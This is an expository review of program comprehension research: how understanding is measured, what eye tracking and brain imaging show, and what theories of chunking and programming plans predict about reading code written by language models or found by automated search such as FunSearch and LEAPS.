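# What program comprehension research predicts about reading machine-generated code

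## How program comprehension is measured, and which programs have no author to ask

Program comprehension means finding out what source code does, how it does it and why, well enough for the task at hand. Researchers have run experiments on it since the 1970s, largely because programmers spend so much of their day on it. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) cites estimates of between 30 and 70 percent of working time. People wrote almost all the code used in these comprehension experiments. Language models and automated searches now produce programs too, and some of these are long and have no author a reader could ask. How far the older findings apply to these programs depends partly on what the experiments measured and who took part.

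### Comprehension, understandability and readability

For most of its history, the field has had no agreed definition of program comprehension. In each experiment, it meant whatever the questions tested. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, tried to fix this by defining comprehension as an intentional act together with a person's "degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code". This definition allows for partial understanding, and how much is enough depends on the goal. A programmer looking for one bug needs a different understanding of the code from a colleague who has to explain all of it.

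The harder word in the definition is "meaning", which Wyrich divides into what the code does, what it should do, and what its author intended. When a person wrote the program, all three exist somewhere, if only in that person's memory. With a generated program (any program whose text a machine produced), the author's intention may not exist, and what the code should do is only as clear as someone's written description of it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) uses this definition in an experiment on how well developers understand programs they obtained from a language model.

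Comprehension happens in a person, and the corresponding property of the code is understandability, or how well people do on tasks that require them to understand it. Researchers measure understandability by correctness and time. Readability is how easy the code looks to read, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate the code. A function with neat indentation and familiar words can get high readability ratings and still leave its reader with a wrong idea of what it computes. Wyrich points to evidence from both code and ordinary prose that readability and understandability do not necessarily correlate.

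Researchers have often confused readability with comprehension. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, gives the example of a much-cited study by Buse and Weimer that has "readability" in its title but asked participants to rate how easy each block of code was to understand. Wyrich and colleagues found seven studies that called a measurement of comprehension "readability". Asking people whether they have understood code can also mislead. Feitelson describes work by Scalabrino's group that separated perceived understanding, where developers say they have understood a function, from actual understanding, where they also answer questions about it correctly.

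### What participants do, and what the tasks miss

In most experiments, researchers show a person some code, set a task, and record the answer and the time. *Understanding Understanding Source Code with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Siegmund, Kästner and colleagues, 2014) used several programs, including a typical one with nine lines of Java that go through the letters of "Hello" from last to first and print "olleH". The participant has to work out what the program prints. The variable that collects the reversed word is named "result", so the participant can't infer the reversal from its name.

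Questions that ask participants to predict a program's output have a single right answer, which a computer can mark. But a participant can find that answer by carrying out the instructions one at a time, without noticing that the program reverses words. Feitelson therefore classes the task as interpretation, a level below comprehension, and suggests a stricter version in which participants study the code and then say, without looking at it, what it would do with a given input.

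How demanding it is to find a fault depends on the fault. People can spot a missing semicolon by scanning the text. Feitelson separates faults of commission, where something wrong is visible in the code, from faults of omission, where something is missing. To notice an omission, a reader must already have an idea of what the code is meant to do, and a program without an author may give very little help with that. For their fault-finding experiment, Oertel and colleagues planted small errors in working Java code, such as an off-by-one number, a plus changed to a minus or a reversed condition, and measured how many the developers caught and how quickly. These are all faults of commission, and the developers had a written description of the task to judge the code against. Without such a description, it is hard to say what would count as a fault.

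Answering questions is the most common task and the hardest to generalize about, because what it measures depends on the questions. Feitelson doubts that asking for the meaning of a variable or the purpose of a call establishes full understanding. Some questions can be answered almost without reading the code. In one study of how well people recall names, the options were "fill_pathname", "full_mathname", "full_pathname" and "full_pathnum", only one of which makes sense as a name.

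Of the ways to measure comprehension, asking people to change a program is the closest to paid work. It also draws on problem-solving and coding skill, so a failure can have several causes. Participants read only what the change requires, which researchers call the as-needed strategy. In a study from the 1980s that Wyrich describes, programmers who instead traced the program systematically were more successful at modifying it. Experiments that give participants only the function to be changed also remove two difficulties of real work, finding the right place in a large system and working out what else the change will affect.

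Different measures can give conflicting results even on the same task. Feitelson reports an experiment by Ajami and colleagues on loops, the instructions that repeat a step. People took a little longer with loops that counted down than with loops that counted up, but they made more errors on loops that started or stopped in an unusual place. The suggested explanation is that time reflects difficulty and errors reflect surprise. Wyrich notes that the few comparisons of the common measures overwhelmingly find no correlation between them. A finding that some feature helps comprehension is therefore safest to read as applying to one task and one measure.

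The question "why is the code like this?" gets the least attention. Feitelson treats knowing the reasons behind a design as a deeper level of understanding than knowing its structure, and expects that experiments cannot reproduce the slow process by which people come to understand a whole system. So the experimental evidence is probably strongest on what code does and weakest on the reasons behind it, which are the part of meaning that generated programs are most likely to lack.

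### Who took part, and how much code they read

The best survey of this work is the mapping study by Wyrich and colleagues, which catalogues the design of 95 comprehension studies published between 1979 and 2019. It covers only bottom-up comprehension, in which readers build up meaning statement by statement, and not top-down comprehension, in which they guess the program's purpose from cues and then check the guess. Its figures therefore describe laboratory research and leave out, for instance, observations of professionals working on full systems.

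The median study had 34 participants, with a range of 5 to 277. All the participants were students in just over half of the studies and professionals in fewer than one in ten. Participants answered comprehension questions in 33 studies, gave a program's output in 26 and wrote a summary in 22. They looked for a bug in seven studies, fixed a bug in three and extended the code in only three. Seventy of the 95 studies measured correctness.

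Forty-five of the studies used Java. In 38, the researchers wrote at least some of the code themselves, while 22 used code from open-source projects and three used proprietary code from industry. The mapping study gives no average length for the snippets, the short pieces of code that participants read, but it reports that individual teams aimed for 3 to 24 lines, 30 to 70 lines, and 50 to 100 lines. The most common criterion for choosing a snippet, stated in 42 studies, was that it be small enough to understand in reasonable time but large enough to be realistic.

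Line counts are only a rough guide to difficulty. Feitelson contrasts a 22-line program about a vehicle, which just increases one number up to a limit, with a much harder 11-line program that counts the 1s in a block of binary data by looking up each half-byte in a table. Researchers chose code they expected people to understand in a reasonable time, within a session. This limits extrapolation, because the studies provide rather little evidence about when code becomes too difficult to understand.

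### Eye tracking and brain imaging

Times and answers show that one program is harder than another, but not what the reader was doing. Eye tracking records some of what the reader was doing. A camera follows the eyes, and software converts the recording into positions on the screen, between 50 and 2,000 times a second depending on the device. Most of the record consists of fixations and saccades. A fixation is a pause on one spot, typically for 100 to 300 milliseconds, during which the reader can take in what is there. A saccade is the jump to the next spot, during which the reader takes in little.

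Researchers treat fixations as a sign of attention and compare their number on each line or word, their duration and their order. *Simultaneous Measurement of Program Comprehension with fMRI and Eye Tracking* (Peitek, Siegmund and colleagues, 2018) repeats a rule from earlier work that long jumps after fixations suggest scanning for some feature, while longer fixations with short jumps suggest checking a hypothesis. The inference from gaze to thought is loose, because a long pause on a line may mean that the line is difficult or that the reader has found the important one.

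Eye tracking is also easier with short programs. *Assessing Python Style Guides* (2024), a study of novices, used problems of at most 11 lines so that the code would fit on the screen, and notes that this may limit how far its results apply to longer programs. Scrolling complicates the analysis because the same point on the screen then shows different code at different times and for different people.

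Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. An active region needs more oxygen, so more oxygen-rich blood flows into it. The scanner can detect this change because blood's magnetic properties depend on how much oxygen it carries. *Program Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers* (2023) describes the raw output as readings taken every few seconds from around a million small blocks of brain, each a few cubic millimetres. Researchers then fit a statistical model to the readings to estimate how strongly each block responded to the task.

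The signal is slow, peaking about 5 seconds after activity begins and taking about 12 seconds to settle after the task ends, according to Siegmund and colleagues. It also mixes understanding with everything else that happens when a person looks at a screen, so each experiment needs a control task that resembles the real one in every respect except comprehension. Siegmund and colleagues had 17 people repeat a cycle twelve times: work out the output of a program for 60 seconds, rest for 30, look for syntax errors in similar code for 30, and rest again. Syntax errors are mistakes in the grammar of the language, such as a bracket of the wrong kind. The activity left after subtracting that recorded during the error search should belong to comprehension.

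The "should" matters because Peitek and colleagues report signs from an earlier study that participants partly understood the code while looking for syntax errors, and kept thinking about the programs when they were supposed to rest. Linking a brain region to a mental process is also an inference. If a region that usually responds to language becomes active, it is reasonable to hypothesize that the reader is processing language, but the activity doesn't show whether the reader has understood the program correctly.

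The scanner strictly limits how long a program can be. The participant lies still and sees a small screen through a mirror, and Siegmund and colleagues estimate that the screen can reasonably show at most 20 lines of text. Scrolling would require hand movements, which risk shifting the head and blurring the measurement. An earlier proposal, *Toward Measuring Program Comprehension with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Siegmund, Brechmann and colleagues, 2012), notes that scrolling would also activate the brain's motor areas, making the results harder to interpret. Time is limited too, because people become restless after about an hour. To find suitable programs, the team first tested 23 on students in an ordinary lab, and dropped six that took more than two minutes on average and one that took less than half a minute. Brain imaging studies of code reading therefore use programs that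 most second-year students can solve in their heads in under two minutes.

### Three kinds of program without an ordinary author

Generated programs differ in how much evidence of someone's intention survives with the code. Model-written code is code that a language model writes in answer to a request, usually in ordinary human style. In the most favourable case, a person asked for the code and checked it, as the developers did in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues. They had a description of the problem, wrote prompts to a chat model, judged its answers, fitted the code into a project and could run tests. This way of working leaves a prompt, perhaps a log of the conversation, a set of tests, and a person who remembers what the program is for. That person may not know why a particular line is written as it is, because they never had to decide how to write it.

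In other cases, no human reads the code before it is delivered. A model working as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools, can write, run and deliver a program by itself. The prompt survives, though it may state only a broad goal for thousands of lines of code. Tests may survive too, but if the model wrote them, they may only confirm what the code already does. The log of the agent's steps can contain explanations that may well be useful, but these are also generated text, and no author can confirm that a stated reason was the real one.

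An automated search produces a program by making many candidates, running each one, scoring it on a test, and building new candidates from the best. In FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, a language model writes the candidates. The score is a precise record of what the search rewarded, and a log can show which earlier programs a candidate came from, but a reader can't learn from either why a particular line is there. The line may have raised the score, or it may have been harmless in a program that scored well for other reasons. Any prompt in such a system is a general request for a better candidate, so a reader can learn little from it about a specific program.

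These categories depend on what people did with the code, so a program can move between them. Someone may check code that nobody had read, or work out why a search-produced program succeeds, but they cannot recover an intention that nobody had.

There are practical reasons to try to understand such programs. Oertel and colleagues note that software projects increasingly use language models, including to produce source code, and that when a model gets something only partly right, a developer has to correct it. They also cite a focus group that saw an organizational risk in accepting responsibility for parts of a system that one does not fully understand. Programs produced by search are often worth understanding because a method that people can extract from a high-scoring program may work on other problems. Some researchers also propose replacing neural networks with readable programs. A network's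 behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, whereas people could in principle inspect each line of a program that does the same job. This helps only if they understand what they inspect, and a program that replaced a useful network would probably be far longer than any in the scanner studies.

If people can understand a synthesized program simply because they can read it, everything that determines its behaviour is in its text, and a patient reader should be able to master even a long search-produced program. If readers understand code through what they already know, they should cope fairly well with model-written code in a familiar style but slow down badly on search-produced programs whose names and patterns match nothing they have seen. If understanding belongs to the people who built the program, readers of a program without an author should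 be able to find out what it does but still struggle to say why it is that way or how to change it safely, however clean the code is.

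## The view that a synthesized program is understandable because it can be read

Researchers who build systems that write programs often give readability as a reason to prefer a program to a neural network. In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, Brown, He and colleagues (2025) used automated search to look for mathematical constructions. They write that code brings "intrinsic interpretability since an expert can directly examine the code".

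The argument starts from the fact that a program's text and the rules of its language determine what the program will do. A reader can change a line and run the program again to see what happens, or remove unnecessary code until the main idea is clear. If the search still produces programs that are too complicated, the people running it can reward simpler ones. None of this requires the program to have an author. But the argument also depends on the premise, usually unstated, that someone who can inspect every line will come to understand the whole program in a reasonable time.

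### Editing programs for a simulated robot

*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument for control programs, which tell an agent how to act. Its system, LEAPS, writes programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Karel's language has only five actions, five tests (such as whether the square ahead is free), conditions and loops. It has no variables, so a program can't contain a misleading name.

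LEAPS gets no task description or examples, only a reward that depends on how well a program did. Assembling a program word by word through trial and error is very inefficient, so LEAPS works in two stages. It first trains a neural network on 35,000 randomly generated programs. One part of the network turns a program into a list of numbers, and another turns the numbers back into a program. The training penalizes differences between the original and rebuilt programs in both text and behaviour, so programs that behave alike tend to get similar numbers.

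The second stage starts when someone sets a task. LEAPS samples many lists of numbers, turns each into a program, runs it and records the reward. It then samples new lists near those that earned the most reward, and repeats this until the search converges or runs out of steps. The result is an ordinary short program that runs without the network.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that people can trust synthesized programs more easily because "one can simply read and interpret them". They add that a reader can find faults before the program runs, and that a record of its run shows which instructions led to an action, so people can contest a bad decision.

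They backed this with a small study. Three people with programming experience, who knew neither the language nor the tasks, tried to improve LEAPS programs for three tasks where the search had fallen short. The participants had 30 minutes per program, including time to learn the language. They first changed up to five statements, then tried again with a limit of three.

| Task | Reward of original program | Mean reward, up to 3 edits | Mean reward, up to 5 edits |
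|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The paper reports average improvements of 97.1 percent with three edits and 125 percent with five. Much of this comes from FourCorner, where the reward started so low that reaching 0.92 is a gain of 268 percent. The average of the three rewards rises from 0.53 to 0.85 with three edits and 0.94 with five, which is still a large gain for half an hour's work on each program.

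It is less clear how much understanding the gain required. The interface showed an animation of each edited program and its reward, so participants could try edits and keep the ones that worked. Nobody wrote programs from scratch for comparison, and participants made the three-edit attempts after practicing with five edits.

One of the edited FourCorner programs printed in the paper shows that a person can improve a program without understanding all of it. Most of the original is a run of about thirty right turns, which spin the robot on the spot. The editor kept nearly all of them and added a loop near the end that walks along the four sides of the grid and puts a marker at each corner. The edited program earned the full reward. The editor evidently understood the language and the task, but did not have to work out why the turns were there, and there may have been no reason.

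### Learning mathematics from FunSearch's programs

The best evidence for the view comes from mathematicians who learned something by reading a search-produced program. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch and applied it to the problem of finding the largest cap set for a given n. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of three in every position. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to n = 6.

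The user of FunSearch supplies a function that scores solutions and a skeleton program with one part left open. For cap sets, the skeleton starts with an empty collection and keeps adding the list with the highest priority that doesn't break the rule. The open part is the function that assigns the priorities. At first it gives every list the same priority, and the search improves it in a loop:

1. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the function from its database, favouring versions that score well and are short.
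2. It puts them into a prompt in order of score, as version 0 and version 1, followed by the bare heading of version 2.
3. A language model writes the body of version 2.
4. FunSearch runs the completed program and scores the result. It throws away programs that exceed the time or memory limit or give an invalid answer.
5. It stores the others with their scores and starts again.

FunSearch divides its database into separate populations, called islands, to keep the programs varied. It periodically clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a good program from a surviving island. The published results took on the order of a million samples from the language model.

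For n = 8, the search found a program that builds a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any known before. The researchers read the priority function and noticed that a list's priority depended on whether the same digit appeared at matching distances from its two ends. They simplified the program by hand and arrived at an explicit construction, which gave them, in their words, "a degree of understanding" of the set.

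Reading the code was even more useful in a related problem, about combining small cap sets into large ones. The code treated twelve positions as four groups of three, an idea that no person had put into the program, and the researchers confirmed that the solution had a matching symmetry. As they recall in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), they then improved the search by restricting it to solutions with such symmetries.

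Romera-Paredes and colleagues make the fairly modest general claim that the programs "tend to be more interpretable than raw solutions", which here are bare lists of 512 vectors. Almost any short program would be easier to learn from than such a list. The conditions also favoured understanding. The readers included experts on the problem, the search was biased towards short programs, and people had written the skeleton, so everyone knew what the priority function was for. The readers also needed only a clue to a better construction, which they could check without explaining every line of the code. Other researchers have since examined whether FunSearch's programs for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible, are as easy to learn from.

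### Making simplicity part of the goal

FunSearch favours short programs when it chooses what to show the language model. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) later made simplicity one of the search's objectives, using AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor at Google DeepMind. AlphaEvolve shows the language model a parent program, a few other programs and all their scores, and the model then proposes find-and-replace edits to the parent.

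The researchers searched for simple programs that accurately predict how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. They used records of 411 people playing 300-round games against simple bots, and collected matching games from four language models. Each candidate program takes in the player's last move, the opponent's last move and the points won, updates its memory, and gives a probability for each possible next move. For each type of player, the researchers discarded any program if another was equally simple and more accurate. From the rest, they chose the simplest program whose accuracy was within 0.005 of the best.

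The researchers then read the chosen programs to compare them. The program for humans uses three numbers to track how often the opponent has played each move. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro uses nine because it also takes into account the opponent's previous move. The researchers suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro won more often than people did because it had a more detailed model of the opponent. A neural network trained on the same games predicted human moves about as well as AlphaEvolve's best program, but it would not have provided this kind of explanation.

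Wang and colleagues measured simplicity by Halstead effort, a software-engineering formula that estimates how much work it takes to understand and write a program. It treats code as a string of operators and operands. Operators are the symbols and keywords that do something, such as a plus sign or "return", and operands are the names and numbers they act on. If n1 and n2 are the numbers of different operators and operands, and N1 and N2 are the total numbers of each, then:

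- Volume: V = (N1 + N2) × log2(n1 + n2)
- Difficulty: D = (n1 / 2) × (N2 / n2)
- Effort: E = D × V

So effort rises with the length of the code, with the variety of its symbols, and with how often the same operands recur. Here is a three-line function that moves an old estimate halfway towards the latest reward, a simplified form of the learning rule in the rock-paper-scissors programs:

```python
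def update(old, reward):
    error = reward - old
    return old + 0.5 * error
```

Counting conventions vary. If "def", "return", the equals sign and the arithmetic signs count as operators, and brackets, commas and colons don't count, the function has six operators, all different, and nine operands, five of them different. Volume is then 15 × log2(11), or about 51.9, and difficulty is 3 × 1.8 = 5.4. Effort is the product of the two, about 280.

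Renaming the variables to "a", "b" and "c" leaves the Halstead effort at 280. Folding the second line into the third, as "return old + 0.5 * (reward - old)", lowers it to about 166, but removes the name "error", which helped the reader understand the difference. Minimizing Halstead effort therefore does not favor good names, and can favor removing helpful intermediate steps. Wang and colleagues addressed this separately by asking for descriptive names and one step per line in their prompt. How well complexity metrics predict human understanding is a separate empirical question.

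Even a short program with sensible names can depend on facts outside its text. In this version of rock-paper-scissors, a win earns 3 points and a loss subtracts 1, but the program for humans checks for rewards of 0.3 and −0.1. Presumably the researchers divided the points by ten, but a reader can't learn that from the function.

A program may also predict behaviour well without describing what causes it. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) warns that searches of this kind can produce different programs that behave identically, so the data cannot distinguish between them. Wang and colleagues therefore treat their programs as hypotheses about how players decide. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) responds to the wider problem with a search that includes checks human modellers would normally carry out themselves.

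Brown and colleagues tried to reward simplicity more directly by having a language model rate how simple and intuitive each program was. The ratings were unreliable, since repeated ratings of the same program covered the whole possible range.

Their experience does support the narrower claim that reading a program can show that it scores well for the wrong reason. They wanted a rule that pairs up certain paths on a grid and gives some insight into why the pairing works. One program got a near-perfect score by searching through paths until it found one with the right property. A mathematician could not tell this from the score, but would reject the program at once after reading the code.

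Experts cannot always learn what they want from reading a program, though. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, showed eight engineers and researchers a search run containing 50 programs. All eight could read code well, but they consistently reported that the code and scores did not convey the strategy behind each program. One of the paper's co-authors, an experienced user of such systems, routinely pasted programs into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was. The number of programs was probably part of the problem, but searches do produce programs in large numbers.

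### A test of interpretability without human readers

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, objected that nobody had tested the claim systematically. Researchers who synthesized control programs commonly printed a few examples and declared them interpretable. The LEAPS editing study went further, but its three participants were too few for a systematic test. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis also point out that a neural network can be written as a program, in a language for adding layers and nodes, so interpretability must depend on something more than being a program.

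Testing this on people is expensive because participants need to know both programming and the subject of the program, so Bashir and colleagues used language models instead. One model, the explainer, reads a program and describes it in ordinary language, with instructions to avoid jargon and not to go line by line. Another, the verifier, checks the description for programming terms and has the explainer rewrite it if it finds any. Without these restrictions, the explainer could dictate the code. A third model, the reconstructor, is given only the description and the rules of the programming language, and writes a program from them. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how similarly the original and rebuilt programs behave. Because the models' output varies, the reconstructor makes five attempts and the best one counts.

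To check the score, the researchers took ten simple tasks in C, such as sorting and computing factorials, and paired a plain solution to each with a winning entry from a contest for deliberately unreadable code. The plain programs all scored 1.0 and the contest entries all scored 0.

They also tested 20 synthesized programs for playing MicroRTS, a simple strategy game, and padded them with lines that have no effect. Without padding, the original programs and the ones rebuilt from their explanations chose the same action in 94.5 percent of game situations. Agreement fell to 86.6 percent with 10 useless lines added and to 73.2 percent with 23. That is no better than the 73.3 percent agreement between the original and a different program picked at random from the same set, where programs tended to be similar. Programs that the language model wrote without any explanation did worse still. For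 ten programs written by people, padding also reduced agreement, from 98 percent to 92 and then 85. This is worrying for programs produced by search, which can pick up useless lines without anyone adding them, as the spinning robot shows.

No human test subjects read any of these programs, and Bashir and colleagues say user studies should remain the gold standard. They assume the reader has the right documentation and enough time, so the score doesn't measure how long understanding takes, which is one of the two things comprehension experiments usually measure. They also advise against using the score as a target for the search, because the system might then learn to get around the ban on dictating code.

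The score also doesn't distinguish a correct account of the reasons for a program from an invented one. One explanation in the paper says a MicroRTS program seeks a balance of workers and heavy units and takes an aggressive stance. The rebuilt program behaved identically, so the explanation received a perfect score. But the original program came from an automated search that played it against other programs, and nobody chose those aims.

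The result also depends on what the language model already knows. The model may know more about strategy games than a beginner who hopes to learn from the program, in which case a high score overestimates how well the beginner would understand it. The model may also fail on a program written in a language unfamiliar to it that a specialist could read easily.

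## The view that readers understand code through what they already know

How well people understand a program also depends on their prior knowledge. A programmer who has written hundreds of loops that add up a list will recognize the next one almost at once, while a beginner has to work out every line. Psychologists who studied programmers in the 1970s and 1980s built their theories on this difference. They argued that people understand a program mainly by matching it to things they already know, so even a short program with nothing hidden can be very hard to understand if nothing in it is familiar.

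### Grouping statements into chunks

A person can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, so nobody remembers even a 20-line program as 20 separate lines. In *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*, Shneiderman and Mayer (1979) proposed that programmers get around this limit by working out what a few statements do together and remembering that as one item, called a chunk. Programmers then combine chunks into larger chunks until they have a single description of the program, for example that it counts how often each word occurs in a text.

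As a rough illustration, if every chunk combined seven smaller items, four rounds of grouping would reduce 2,401 statements to one idea. But a reader who can't see what the first seven statements have in common has to remember all seven separately while reading the rest of the program.

Readers need to know general programming ideas, such as how to swap two values or search a sorted list, to see what statements have in common. Shneiderman and Mayer called this semantic knowledge. They distinguished it from syntactic knowledge, such as where a language requires a semicolon, which people learn by rote and easily forget. Semantic knowledge largely carries over from one programming language to another, so a second language is usually easier to learn than the first.

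Their best-known evidence comes from a memory test. Seventy-nine people, from nonprogrammers to experienced professionals, tried to memorize two FORTRAN programs of about 20 statements each and write them down. One program worked, and the other had its lines shuffled. The nonprogrammers did about equally badly on both, while the professionals did very well on the working program and poorly on the shuffled one.

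The two listings came from different programs, so the shuffled one might have been harder to remember anyway, but the nonprogrammers' results make this less likely. When the professionals made mistakes, they changed the order of statements where it made no difference, or replaced a variable's name throughout, so what they wrote down still did the same job. They had apparently remembered what the program did and rebuilt the text from that.

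In other experiments, the same feature of a program helped some readers and not others. FORTRAN's older IF statement sends the program to one of three places depending on whether a number is negative, zero or positive. The newer one tests whether a condition is true. Twenty-four first-term students understood programs better with the newer statement, but 24 advanced programmers did equally well with both. Flowcharts tended to help students whose courses had emphasized them and hinder students whose courses hadn't.

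Shneiderman and Mayer also report an experiment on dividing programs into parts. Thirty students read one of three versions of a program in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions. The average score was 89.5 out of 100 when each part had a clear function, 77.3 when the program was undivided, and 67.9 when the divisions were arbitrary. With ten students per version, the differences weren't statistically significant. In a second group, whose course had given little attention to dividing programs, the version with clear parts had the lowest average, but those differences weren't significant either. If the first result is right, dividing a program helps only when each part does something the reader can recognize. Nothing steers an automated search toward such divisions unless its score rewards them.

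### Beacons and programming plans

Chunking describes bottom-up comprehension, but Ruven Brooks proposed in 1983 that readers often work top-down. In his theory, a programmer translates a problem in the world, such as calculating wages, through several intermediate stages into code, and a reader tries to recover that translation. The reader guesses early what the program is for, looks for evidence, and refines the guess into more specific ones. Beacons are the features of the code that provide this evidence. If a function is named "bubbleSort", an experienced reader expects code that swaps neighbouring elements of a list. Finding the swap confirms the guess, and the reader can skip much of the detail.

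Brooks's theory assumes that readers are recovering a programmer's translation of a problem into code. A program produced by search involves no such translation, so when a reader guesses what a part is for, there may sometimes be no right answer.

In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich described two kinds of knowledge that experienced readers of code have. The first is programming plans, the stock pieces of code for common tasks. For example, the plan for a running total is to set a variable to zero, then add each new number to it. A counter is a different plan, although it also works by adding to a variable. The second is what they called rules of discourse, the conventions for combining plans into programs, such as the rule that a variable's name should reflect what the variable does.

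They tested this with programs in two versions. Both versions worked, but one followed the conventions and the other broke one of them. Novices and experienced programmers saw a program with something missing and had to fill the gap. One pair looked roughly like this, translated into Python:

```python
max_value = 0
for number in numbers:
    if number ___ max_value:
        max_value = number
print(max_value)
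```

The missing symbol is ">", because the program keeps the largest number it has seen. In the unconventional version, the first line sets the variable to 1,000,000 instead. That makes sense only if the program is looking for the smallest number, so the answer is "<" and the variable's name is misleading. A reader can find this out by working through the statements, but one who recognizes the usual plan for finding a maximum will probably write ">".

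The experienced programmers did much better than the novices on conventional programs but lost much of that advantage on unconventional ones. This suggests that much of their skill lies in knowing what programs usually look like. If they were simply better at tracing a program's instructions, they should have kept their lead, because the unconventional program uses the same operations as the conventional one and isn't longer.

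Plans may not be the main way experts store a program. In a later experiment, eighty professional programmers read short programs and seemed to remember them more by the order in which the instructions run than by the goals the instructions serve. Plans may also be specific to a particular programming community. Highlighting a program's plan structure helped experienced Pascal programmers with tasks that depended on that structure, but the same cues didn't help experienced BASIC programmers. So a program can follow conventions closely and still be unfamiliar to a given reader.

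### Reading one function with and without its names

Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension*, compared reading with familiar cues to reading without them. One of their functions computes the average of a list of numbers. The original is in Java, and in Python it would be:

```python
def arrayAverage(array):
    counter = 0
    sum = 0
    while counter < len(array):
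        sum = sum + array[counter]
        counter = counter + 1
    average = sum / counter
    return average
```

The reader forms a hypothesis from the function's name before reading the first statement. To compute an average, a program has to add up the numbers, count them, and divide. The reader looks for these three steps and finds the adding and counting inside the loop and the division just after it. This takes a few seconds and doesn't require tracing the code with actual numbers.

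It can also lead to mistakes. Suppose the counter started at 1 instead of 0. The loop would skip the first number but the division would still use the full count, so the answer for 2, 4 and 9 would be about 4.33 instead of 5. The code would still contain everything the reader expected, so someone checking only for those parts could easily miss the fault.

In one of the scrambled versions, "arrayAverage" became "ayyaoAwyyaky" and "counter" became "mgqakyy". The words "sum" and "average" remained, so a reader could still guess the purpose from them. If those were scrambled as well, the reader would have to do something like the following with the numbers 2, 4 and 9, where A is the variable that was "counter" and B the one that was "sum":

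| Point in the program | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 | 0 |
| After the first pass | 1 | 2 |
| After the second pass | 2 | 6 |
| After the third pass | 3 | 15 |

The function then divides 15 by 3 and returns 5. The reader can now answer a question about the output but may not know what the function is for. To work that out, the reader has to notice that A counts the numbers and B adds them up, and then recognize that a total divided by a count is an average.

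The last step depends on prior knowledge, even though the reader started with no cues. Someone who had never heard of an average could follow every statement and describe the calculation accurately without understanding its purpose. Even knowledgeable readers can have this problem with a program produced by search, because it may do something no one has a concept for yet. The mathematicians who learned from FunSearch's cap-set program could understand it because they already knew about symmetry.

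### Brain activity during bottom-up comprehension

In their 2014 experiment, Siegmund and colleagues used uninformative variable names so that participants had to read bottom-up. Working out the programs' output activated five brain regions more than searching for syntax errors did, all in the left hemisphere. Based on other studies of these regions, the researchers linked two to working memory, attention and problem solving, and three to language.

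They suggested that readers interpret individual words and symbols, then combine these into statements and larger chunks, while silently repeating the values of variables to remember them. If so, a program with more variables than a person can rehearse should be hard to understand. This is discouraging for long programs without familiar cues, though the experiment used no program longer than 18 lines.

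The evidence for the language part of this model turned out to be weak because it relied on reverse inference, which means inferring a mental process from an active brain region. Most regions take part in several mental processes, and the team decided by discussion which of those processes were relevant to reading code. For example, they disregarded one region's link to speaking because nobody spoke in the scanner.

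*Program Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers* points out another problem with the 2014 study, which located activity on a standard map of the brain. Language regions lie very close to regions for general problem solving, and their exact positions differ between people, so the same point on the map can belong to the language system in one person and the problem-solving system in another.

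### Whether reading code is like reading language

Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, allowed for these differences between people by locating the two systems in each participant individually. To find the language system, they compared reading sentences with reading made-up words. To find the other, called the multiple demand system, they compared easy and hard versions of a task in which people remember the positions of squares. The multiple demand system covers parts of the front and sides of the brain in both hemispheres and responds to many kinds of demanding task.

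They also separated understanding code from carrying out what it describes. Understanding the statement "x = 10 + 20" means seeing that x will hold the sum of two numbers, while carrying it out means working out that the sum is 30. Participants solved some problems written as code and others that described the same operations in English sentences, so any extra activity during the code problems should come from understanding the code.

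Twenty-four people read Python, and another 19 read ScratchJr, a language for young children that uses pictures instead of text. In both groups, the multiple demand system responded more strongly to code than to the matching sentences, even though people generally took longer to respond to the sentences. The language system responded less to code than to sentences. Python produced a stronger response there than made-up words did, but ScratchJr did not.

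Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They recruited 17 people and analysed data from 15, who had programmed for 11 years on average. Participants studied a five-line Python function for 24 seconds, saw an input for 6 seconds, and then judged whether a proposed output was correct. In the control task, they memorized code whose words and symbols were scrambled within each line. The same people also solved problems in formal logic, algebra and English grammar, and did a simple task that required close attention to digits.

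The regions that responded to real code overlapped most with those for formal logic. They overlapped less with those for the other three tasks, and the differences among those three were not statistically reliable. People took longer to respond to the scrambled code than to the real code, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the activity. The researchers could also predict from the pattern of activity whether someone was reading a loop or a conditional statement, with 65 to 68 percent accuracy in the main regions, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

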